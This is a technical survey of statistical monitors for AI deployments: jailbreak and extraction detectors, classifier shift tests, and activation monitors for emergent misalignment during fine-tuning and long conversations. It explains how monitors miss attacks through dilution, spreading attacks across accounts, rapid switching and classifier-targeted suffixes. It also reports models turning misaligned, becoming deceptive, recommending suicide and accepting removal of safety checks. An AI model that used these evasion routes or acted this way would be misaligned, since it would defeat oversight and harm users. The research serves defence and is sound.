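Attack prompts usually arrive mixed with harmless ones. Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 on benign prompts and 2 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the operator charts the average score of a window of n prompts. If a share ρ of them are attacks, the average rises by 2ρ. Chance variation in the average has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. To detect 80% of such windows with false alarms on 1% of benign ones, the operator needs approximately

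n = (2.33 + 0.84)² / (2ρ)²

The window size n is about 1,000 prompts if 5% are attacks and 25,000 if 1% are. Halving the share of attacks quadruples the window. For the service with 100 harmful requests in a million, n is about 250 million, or more than eight months of traffic. The same scores applied to single prompts would catch 37% of the attacks immediately, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Windows are therefore useful for attacks that are concentrated in an account, an application or a period.

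A larger window doesn't always help. The formula assumes that benign prompts vary independently, but shared causes can lead many users to send similar prompts. In an example from *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, a homework deadline leads hundreds of students to ask about the same problems. If such causes make the average benign score vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.02, no window, however large, can detect a share below about 3% at these error rates. In the paper's tests, no detector had both a controlled false-alarm rate and useful power when the attacker controlled 2.5% of accounts or less.

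Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured the effect of dilution directly. Their detector is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. It converts each prompt to a text embedding and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the benign reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

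If a share ρ of the prompts in a window comes from an attacker, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of pure attack traffic. When ρ is 5%, it is 1/400 of that value. The table shows results for windows of 1,500 prompts, averaged over 14 pairings of extraction attacks with normal traffic. The last column shows results for a Mahalanobis distance adapted to the same windows.

| Attack share of the window | Flagged by MMD | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
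|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis distance looks better at a 5% share, but it also flags one in seven benign windows. Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five of the 14 pairings. Reducing it from 1,500 prompts to 100 lowered MMD's detection rate at a 5% share from 74.4% to 1.2%.

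These false-alarm rates are per window. A service that split a million requests a day into windows of 1,500 would test 667 windows, and a rate of 0.3% would give about two false alarms a day. A single-prompt monitor with a 1% rate would raise far more, but the window-based monitor would miss attacks scattered evenly through the traffic.

### A two-sample test on activations

Liu and colleagues' detector uses only text. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test* applies a calibrated test of this kind to the monitored model's activations. The test compares a batch of incoming prompts with a reference set of benign traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks. It produces an anomaly score for the whole batch and features that help locate the difference. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. The paper treats dilution as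 one of the main difficulties, since benign prompts greatly outnumber attacks in a real batch.

An attack-free reference set may be hard to get from live traffic, where some attacks go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues tested a text-based detector whose reference set contained attack prompts. With 1% contamination, the detection rate for windows with a 5% attack share fell from 60% to 31%. With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 63% of clean windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share. The contaminated reference set matched the attacked windows, so clean traffic looked abnormal.

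### Persist-3

A different use of a stream is to find out when attackers have changed their methods. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, define an attack source as a particular jailbreak method used against a particular model. Their monitor, Persist-3, has examples from several known sources and should raise an alarm when prompts start to come from a source that it does not know. It works as follows:

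1. Take the model's activation for each prompt before it replies, and project it with PCA to at most 32 dimensions.
2. For each known source k, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance between the projected activation and that source's mean, using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance.
3. Convert the distance to a conformal p-value, pₖ. The calibration set consists of held-out prompts from source k, and a small value is evidence against that source.
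4. Average −ln pₖ over the last ten prompts, separately for each source.
5. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the ten prompts.
6. Raise an alarm if this minimum reaches the threshold three times in a row.

If the prompts come from source k, −ln pₖ averages about 1. The main experiment used a threshold of 2.56, which corresponds to a geometric mean p-value of about 0.08. The monitor raises an alarm only if the last ten prompts fit every known source at least this badly at three successive positions.

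The minimum in step 5 is necessary because a prompt from one known source is usually far from all the others, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any source fitted badly would do so constantly. But because the monitor averages before taking the minimum, it may also raise an alarm when the attacker switches from one known source to another, even though every prompt is of a familiar kind. For example, if the window holds five prompts from each source, and the evidence averages 1 against a prompt's own source and 5 against the other, both sources get an average of 3. After such a switch, the monitor raised an alarm in 507 of 10,640 test streams, always within the first 11 prompts.

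### A runs rule for prompts

Step 6 belongs to an old family of methods that raise an alarm on a pattern of points. Engineers often supplement three-sigma limits with runs rules, which raise an alarm when, for example, two out of three points lie beyond two standard errors on the same side. Qian and colleagues cite these rules as closely related to their own, along with a radar rule that declares a detection when at least M of N successive tests exceed a threshold. Step 6 is the case where M and N are both three, so all three tests must exceed the threshold. Delay timers on plant alarms also require an unbroken run.

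The points on a Persist-3 chart are far from independent because successive ten-prompt averages share nine prompts. Three successive averages cover only 12 prompts, and in Qian and colleagues' bound on the false-alarm rate they count as about 11 independent observations instead of 30. Three exceedances in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the points were independent.

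Requiring a run of exceedances helps mainly by allowing a lower threshold. Known sources tended to produce isolated exceedances and unseen sources produced longer runs, so the requirement removes many false alarms. Qian and colleagues varied the required run length and reset the threshold each time on known sources, with the same limits on false alarms. On streams with 40 prompts before a switch and 40 after it, detection of unseen sources rose from 21% for a single exceedance to 43% for two, 47% for three and 52% for four. The average delay rose from 7.8 prompts to 10.0. They had chosen a run length of three before seeing these results.

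### Short memory or long memory

Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a cumulative method that never discards old evidence. For each prompt, SR-DKW takes the largest p-value over the known sources, adds a margin for calibration error to get p, and updates a running total:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (1 + b(1 − 2p))

Here b is a constant between 0 and 1. A p-value below 0.5 makes the multiplier greater than 1, so weak evidence can accumulate over hundreds of prompts, much as it does in a CUSUM.

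The experiments used eleven attack methods and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each run, the researchers withheld one method to serve as the unseen source. Each stream had 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the unseen one. The researchers set all thresholds using only known sources.

| Method | Unseen sources detected | Alarms after a switch between known sources |
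|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW, full history | 64.8% | 0.3% |
| SR-DKW, last ten prompts only | 37.7% | 0.3% |

Neither Persist-3 nor the full SR-DKW raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. SR-DKW's advantage seems to come from its long memory, since it did worse than Persist-3 when it kept only ten prompts (last row). All these detection rates are uncertain because there were only eleven attack methods. The 95% intervals are 34–63% for Persist-3 and 49–79% for the full SR-DKW.

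Persist-3's short memory also has advantages. Twelve prompts after a switch, the old source no longer affects its decision, and an investigator knows that the cause of an alarm lies in the last twelve prompts. An SR-DKW alarm may rest on evidence from hundreds of prompts. SR-DKW's false-alarm rate also rises more with stream length. In a separate test with fixed thresholds on streams from one known source, it rose from zero over 40 prompts to 14.8% over 1,000, while Persist-3's rose from 0.05% to 1.0%. An operator should therefore set a cumulative detector's threshold using streams as long as those it will monitor.

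Detection depended heavily on how much the new attack differed from the old ones. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known source, measured as the average evidence against that source. This distance covers only the retained PCA directions. Persist-3 is in effect a set of T² charts, one for each source, without a Q chart, so it cannot detect a new attack that differs only in the discarded directions. However, doubling the number of dimensions to 64 did not improve detection.

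Rapid switching is a more serious problem. When the stream alternated between known and unseen sources every three prompts, the monitor raised an alarm during only 8% of the unseen segments, compared with 45% when each segment had 12 prompts. Switching among known sources every five prompts caused a false alarm in 61% of streams. If an operator combined traffic from several attackers, their prompts would interleave in a similar way, so Persist-3 is better suited to a single account's stream.

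### What the alarms add to a guardrail

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 to see whether a stream monitor would help two existing guardrails, MTK and the text classifier Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream to stricter review, and the researchers counted each escalated attack as blocked.

| Guardrail | Successful attacks blocked: alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
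|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points may come from the number of prompts escalated and not from recognising new sources. Adding escalations can never reduce the number of blocked attacks. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the replay doesn't show whether their monitors are better than any other trigger that escalates as often. A rough calculation gives reason to doubt that they are. The streams contained 29,200 prompts, of which 1,729 were successful attacks, and MTK alone stopped 682 of these. If MTK flagged 62% of the prompts, as it did in streams of known attacks, about 9% of the prompts it passed were successful attacks. Escalating those prompts at random would then have stopped about nine attacks per 100 escalations, whereas Persist-3 stopped 7.3. The same calculation for Prompt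 Guard 2 gives 6.1 for random escalation and 5.3 for Persist-3.

All these streams contained only attack prompts. Persist-3 can show that attacks are of a new kind, but it was not designed to distinguish attacks from benign use. A run of cooking questions would probably raise an alarm because it doesn't resemble any known jailbreak. In a live service, a separate filter would first have to select suspicious prompts, and a new attack that the filter missed would never enter the stream. Adding benign traffic as another known source might help, but it is so varied that a single mean and covariance would describe it poorly.

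Within these limits, an operator can still treat an alarm as a sign that a defence calibrated on known attacks may be out of date. This matters for detectors like MTK, whose detection rates varied widely with the attacks in the reference set.

### Shifts in a safety classifier's scores

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored streams of 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Leong tracked the scores of a safety classifier that reads text rather than activations, so the results concern activations only indirectly. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream.

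All 800 streams eventually triggered an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and a matching benign stream triggered none. With windows of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. This was an easy test, because the traffic changed completely at one moment. In a simulation with steady dilution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed an attack share of about 20% to reach 80% detection. CUSUM and EWMA charts reached 80% detection at a share of 4%, but took over 900 prompts. At 12%, the CUSUM chart took 88 prompts.

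The false-alarm rate again depended on the benign traffic, rising from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong replaced the benign prompts with a mixture that included general conversation, code and creative writing. Using a window of prompts also could not recover information that the scores had lost. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make one classifier rate them as safe. The monitor that used this classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A monitor that used scores from Llama Guard, which the suffixes had not targeted, raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

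### What an operator can do after a stream alarm

A stream alarm is evidence about a group of prompts. Xie lists suitable responses: recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. None of these requires the operator to know who caused the change. Blocking users would be much harder to justify, because if 10% of the prompts in a flagged window are attacks, blocking the whole window would stop nine harmless prompts for every attack.

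The alarm greatly reduces the number of prompts a reviewer must read to find an attack. A reviewer who reads 30 random prompts from the flagged window has a 96% chance of finding at least one. In ordinary traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the reviewer would have to read over 30,000 prompts for the same chance.

The operator can also split the window by account or application and test each part. If most of the attacks come from one account, they will dominate that account's traffic. Liu and colleagues' detector found nearly all windows in which at least half the prompts were attacks, even when the window held only 100 prompts. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, and splitting by account fails if the attacker spreads the attacks over many accounts.

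When the group test in *The Limits of Query Monitoring* raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the copying campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. The test also could not distinguish copying a model from evaluating one. Harmless groups of three or ten accounts that ran a standard mathematics benchmark triggered it in about 80% of weeks, as often as a copying campaign did. The study recommends human review before any enforcement.

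It also proposes an experiment in which the operator slows the flagged group's service during randomly chosen periods and checks whether the group's work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test exposed every campaign that reassigned its work. But a legitimate team with backup accounts also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time, and a test with twelve one-week periods takes about a quarter of a year.

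Someone has to judge some of the results to find out whether a shift does harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) charts an estimated error rate instead of a distance from normal. Another model labels a large sample, and a small set of true labels is used to correct its bias. Suppose the labelling model marks 3% of 10,000 answers as wrong. On 200 answers that people have also checked, the model marks 2.5% as wrong and people mark 4%. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is 3 + (4 − 2.5) = 4.5%. The method raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the average error rate since deployment has risen above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance, so a change in topics that causes no extra errors should not trigger one.

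This requires new labels in every period, and the long-run average responds slowly to problems that start late. If a model works normally for 100 weeks and its error rate then rises by five percentage points, the average takes another 25 weeks to rise by one point.

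## Experiments on telling harmful from harmless change in fine-tuning and long conversations

Zhang and colleagues' error-rate chart needs new human labels in every period. It would take less work to chart a signal in the activations that responds to harmful changes but not harmless ones. Researchers have looked for such a signal mainly in two slow processes, fine-tuning and long conversations.

### Emergent misalignment as a slow fault

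Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code; for instance, it said that AI should enslave humanity. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

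Because this fault is in the weights, even an ordinary message such as "I feel bored" can get a harmful reply. No single activation has to look strange, because the change may be a small shift, shared by many prompts, that grows during training. It therefore makes sense to average the activations over a fixed set of prompts and repeat the measurement during training.

### Seven directions fixed in the original model

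Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five standing instructions telling the original model to show the trait and five telling it to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations for each set of instructions, read at the last token before the reply. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two sets' average activations, scaled to length 1. The directions stay fixed after that.

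Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the partly trained model and averaged the activations. The drift along a trait is

drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d / |h̄₀|

where h̄₀ is the average activation before fine-tuning and h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k, a saved copy of the model. Each checkpoint thus yields seven numbers.

To fit the monitor, Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data were insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the model complied with some harmful requests. In a PCA of the final drifts, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance. Harmlessness and helpfulness fell along this axis while power-seeking rose. Some of this concentration would occur even with random drift, because the seven directions overlap. When the researchers simulated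 drift in random directions, the main axis accounted for up to 54.5% of the variance in 95% of the simulations.

For each model, they then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. They measured the true rate by having GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 72 open-ended questions. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%. With 72 answers, the threshold falls between four and five misaligned answers, so chance affects the labels as well as the alarms.

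The test used 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table gives the version of each alternative that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
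|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Distance along the main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the change in average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven leading PCA directions of the activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Detection depended on what the directions represented. Seven directions for traits such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Detection also depended on the statistical method, since a linear regression on the same seven trait numbers missed 16.6% and had 21.1% false alarms.

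This monitor learns from labelled examples of the fault, so it is closer to a probe than to a normal-data detector, even though it measures distance from a starting point. The new datasets also resembled the old ones. Two of the three consisted of harmful advice, some of it medical. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted the monitors without any harmful advice, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out a dataset that encouraged reckless sports, the monitors missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint on three of the four models. Those three monitors had only three dangerous checkpoints in total to learn from.

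### Equal drift, different behaviour

Two fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B ended at almost the same distance along the main axis, about 0.49, but the model trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. A chart of the main axis would not have distinguished them, although their full seven-number profiles differed. This pair is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a test of the solution, because the monitor was trained on insecure-code runs.

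Direction alone doesn't separate harmful from harmless change either. On Llama and Gemma, harmless mathematics and bad medical advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction relative to the main axis, but the bad medical advice moved them further. On Mistral and Qwen, the shifts differed in both size and direction. The random forest can use either size or direction, and can learn a different rule for each model.

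The 12 runs in the main test that stayed harmless were all trained on number sequences, which generally moved the activations little, so they were easy to recognize as harmless. In a harder, matched test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the safe ones to rates below 0.5%. On Llama, the harmless runs drifted 72% as far as the harmful ones, but the misalignment rate the monitor predicted for them was only 21% as high. On Qwen, the two figures were 65% and 39%.

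At the usual threshold, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%. It flagged none of the 12 harmless runs at their final checkpoint. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints, all with rates only a little above the 6% line. The prompts were identical in the two conditions, so topic cannot explain the result, although it could for several of the normal-data detectors. Tone might still contribute, since reckless and cautious stories differ in more than their harmfulness.

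### Little advance warning

In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. On average, it came 0.4 training steps before the crossing, with checkpoints ten steps apart. All five alarms counted as false came early, in runs that later crossed 6%.

The monitor's main benefit is therefore that it takes less computation. It needs one pass over 115 prompts, whereas the behavioural test requires the model to write answers and a second model to grade them. If 1% of the checkpoints at a fine-tuning service were dangerous, only about a third of the alarms would be correct at these error rates. That is acceptable if an alarm only triggers the full behavioural test.

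### Where the size of the drift misleads

With LoRA, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the drift levelled off within ten steps, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. Random forests fitted to the full profile of LoRA runs still ranked these checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but missed 21.7% of the dangerous ones. Forests that used only the main axis missed 34.8%. Lowering the full-profile monitor's threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut its misses to 8.9%, with 2.6% false alarms, but finding that threshold required labels from the new runs. As in Shire and Kim's experiments with model updates, the ranking transferred better than the threshold.

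Long harmless training caused the opposite error, false alarms. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the models stayed below 6% misalignment for all 626 steps, yet an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues reduced these errors by adding the number of steps and the drift per step to the alarm, and by including a long harmless run in the calibration data. The new alarm flagged no Alpaca checkpoints on three models and 2.8% on Gemma, and it missed no dangerous checkpoints in equally long runs on risky financial advice. Alarms that used all seven traits instead of the main axis did worse here, and one flagged 95% of the harmless checkpoints on Llama. Using all seven traits evidently requires calibration data that cover more kinds of harmless training.

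The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, presumably because it measures change from the starting point. After refitting, it flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%, and no higher threshold gave both few misses and few false alarms. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model may not know whether it was already misaligned.

### Persona features

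Nghiem and colleagues chose their directions in advance. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for theirs among 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Run 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after a harmful fine-tune, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take 1,000 leading candidates and add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, to see which ones cause misaligned answers.
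3. Subtract the strongest ones from the misaligned models' activations, to see whether misalignment falls.

Ten features remained. The most effective, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Among the models they examined, the rise in its activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, even when they measured it on a single prompt. But they had selected the feature partly because it rose in many of the same misaligned models, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it would be on new models. An operator would also need to know how often harmless fine-tuning raises the feature's activation.

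Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on mixtures with different shares of bad data. The toxic-persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. Because the experiment compared finished models, it does not show that the feature gives early warning within a single training run.

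A second case is more encouraging about detecting unfamiliar faults. GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The toxic-persona feature had been found through a different kind of misbehaviour, but it was still more active in this model than in one trained on honest solutions.

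*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports even earlier detection with less supervision. The method passes the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations through a sparse autoencoder, discards features linked to style, and sums the squares of the rest. The control limit is two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. On a model with half a billion parameters, the method detected training data with 1% harmful medical advice at an AUROC of 1.000. A method that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning produced harmful answers only from 7.5%. Harmless fine-tunes on a legal persona gave an AUROC of about 0.5, but this comparison changed the subject as well as the harmfulness, so it is less informative than the matched sports experiment. The test of the models' answers was also small. If 30 prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

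### Answers that hide the change

A gap between activations and behaviour can also come from how the behaviour is tested. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used Nghiem and colleagues' published code on two other sets of fine-tunes. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned it on medical advice, varying the proportion that was harmful, then measured how often it turned down offers of more resources or influence than its task needed. The table shows how many percentage points lower that rate was than for a model trained only on correct advice.

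| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

Kaplan first measured how much the result varies when nothing has changed, which few behavioural studies do. Two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. Across 40 models and settings, the difference was statistically significant in only two, as expected by chance. With reasoning on, the test could reliably detect only falls of about 3 points or more, so the fall of 1.2 points at a 75% share is indistinguishable from no change.

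The internal readings rose steadily with the harmful share, in line with the right-hand column. Someone who tested the model only with reasoning on would have called those readings false alarms at harmful shares up to 75%. Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, so they do not show what the activations look like while the model reasons its way to an acceptable answer. The results still show that whether a change is labeled "harmless" can depend on whether reasoning is on, a setting that operators often change to save money.

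### Which features move in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for persona features on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the field itself. In all four, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active. Features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

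Most of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many tracked particular tokens or the layout of a conversation. The size of a feature's shift also did not predict whether it could cause misalignment. About 20% of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked by their descriptions caused misalignment when added to an aligned model, while features drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never did. A chart of the total shift over all features would therefore mostly reflect changes unrelated to harm. Someone has to choose which features to watch, using either labels or a judgement about what the features mean.

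### The Assistant Axis

A model can also move away from its usual character during a conversation, with no change to its weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations over the tokens of answers that fully adopted a role, and did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the normal average minus the average over all roles. A reply's position is the projection of its average activation onto this axis, and a high value means the model is close to its usual character.

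Other language models then played users in staged conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in their usual range in coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one staged case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted gradually as a distressed user grew attached to it, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

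The position of each reply depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests displacement that accumulates. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. In another case, Qwen 3 32B received a jailbreak prompt to act as a broker of inside information. A series of practical questions then brought it back to its normal range, where it refused the next harmful request about half the time. An alarm that averages over many turns would react slowly to such movements in either direction.

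### Harmless role-play on the same axis

Lu and colleagues first asked the model to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then sent it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value. Position explained only 15–27% of the variance in the harmful-reply rate. In these experiments, replies near the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones, but an unusual position was a poor guide to whether the character was dangerous. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

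Harmless conversations can move a model's activations away from the Assistant. Requests to write in a particular author's voice did this, as did disclosures by vulnerable users. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that strengthening sparse-autoencoder features that are active in stories moved activations from the Assistant towards role-play characters on a similar axis. The model may therefore use some of the same mechanisms for telling a story and for adopting another persona. An operator who sets the control limit on coding questions should expect false alarms when users ask for help with fiction.

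Lu and colleagues also intervened along the axis, raising the projection back to a fixed level whenever it fell below it. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. But the level was close to the average for normal Assistant replies, so an alarm set there would go off on roughly half of ordinary replies. That rate is acceptable for a correction that does little damage when it is unnecessary, but it would give a reviewer too many false alarms to check.

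The finding that coding keeps models in character may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations after long sessions of coding with tools and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset the drift, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely did. Much of this drift may be harmless, since a coding agent can still write good code after its tone has changed.

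### Faults that nobody planted

Most of this evidence comes from training runs that researchers had labelled or conversations they had staged, not from misbehaviour first found in deployed models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could grade it automatically, and compared models before and after a short fine-tune. To test part of the harder task, they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts designed to bring out misalignment. The toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them there without knowing what to look for.

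Wang and colleagues also describe one fault that nobody had planted. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request and given no refusal training, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with everyday problems. Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data could make it do so more often. The researchers identified the problem from the model's answers, not from its activations.

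## Finding what caused an alarm

A Q chart combines all the sensors in one number, so the engineer cannot tell from an alarm which part of the plant to inspect. Since the 1990s, engineers have traced such alarms back to individual variables with the same PCA model that raised them. This works fairly well when one sensor fails but much less well when several do. It also requires variables whose meaning is known, which a language model lacks.

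### Contributions to Q

Q is a sum of squared errors with one term for each variable, so the simplest way to divide up an alarm is to look at the terms separately. The contribution of variable i is

cᵢ = (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

A contribution plot shows these values as bars, and the engineer starts with the tallest.

Suppose three thermometers in one tank normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair. The engineer keeps one component, which weights the three equally, so each thermometer's rebuilt value is the average of the three readings. The 99% limit for Q is about 0.9. The table gives readings in standard deviations from normal.

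| Fault | Readings | Rebuilt values | Errors | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1 reads high | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Thermometers 1 and 2 read high | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 4 |

With one faulty thermometer, the faulty one gets the tallest bar, but the two healthy ones still account for a third of Q. Engineers call this smearing. The model compresses all the readings into one score and then rebuilds every reading from that score, so an error in one sensor spreads to the others. With two faulty thermometers, the healthy one gets the tallest bar. An engineer can't detect this mistake from the errors alone, because a single fault, with thermometer 3 reading three standard deviations too low, would leave the same errors. The readings differ, so the two cases can be separated by multiplying each error by its reading, which is another way of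 dividing up Q. This gives 3, 3 and 0 for the faulty pair and 0, 0 and 6 for the single fault.

Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, demonstrated smearing with two temperatures and a pressure from 45 normal batches of an industrial process. They simulated a new batch in which one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through. The other temperature followed its normal course exactly, yet its error became large. They recommend giving each contribution its own control limit, since some variables always fit the model poorly. They then recommend checking the suspect variable's raw readings. They also warn against trusting errors from later in the batch, because by then the model no longer describes the process.

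### Reconstruction and fault signatures

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed correcting each sensor in turn and measuring how far Q falls. The largest reduction that a correction to sensor i can achieve is

Rᵢ = (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the error that appears in sensor i when its own reading rises by 1 and the others stay the same, which is 2/3 for each thermometer. When only thermometer 1 is faulty, the three values of R are 6, 1.5 and 1.5, and correcting thermometer 1 reduces Q to zero.

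Alcala and Qin proved that if one sensor fails while all the others read exactly normal, no healthy sensor can have a higher R than the faulty one. Ordinary contributions don't have this guarantee. Suppose an engineer keeps two components for three sensors, so that all errors lie along one remaining direction, with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If sensor 3 is off by nine standard deviations, the contributions are 4, 4 and 1, so the faulty sensor has the lowest, and a larger fault would not change the proportions. All three values of R are 9, a tie that the guarantee allows, and correcting any one of the sensors would bring Q to zero.

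Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults, most of them modest in size. Among the faults that Q detected, reconstruction identified the right sensor in 90.9% of cases and ordinary contributions in 78.3%. The choice of statistic mattered even more. When they divided up a weighted sum of Q and T² instead of Q alone, reconstruction identified the right sensor in 97.9% of the same cases and ordinary contributions in 95.3%.

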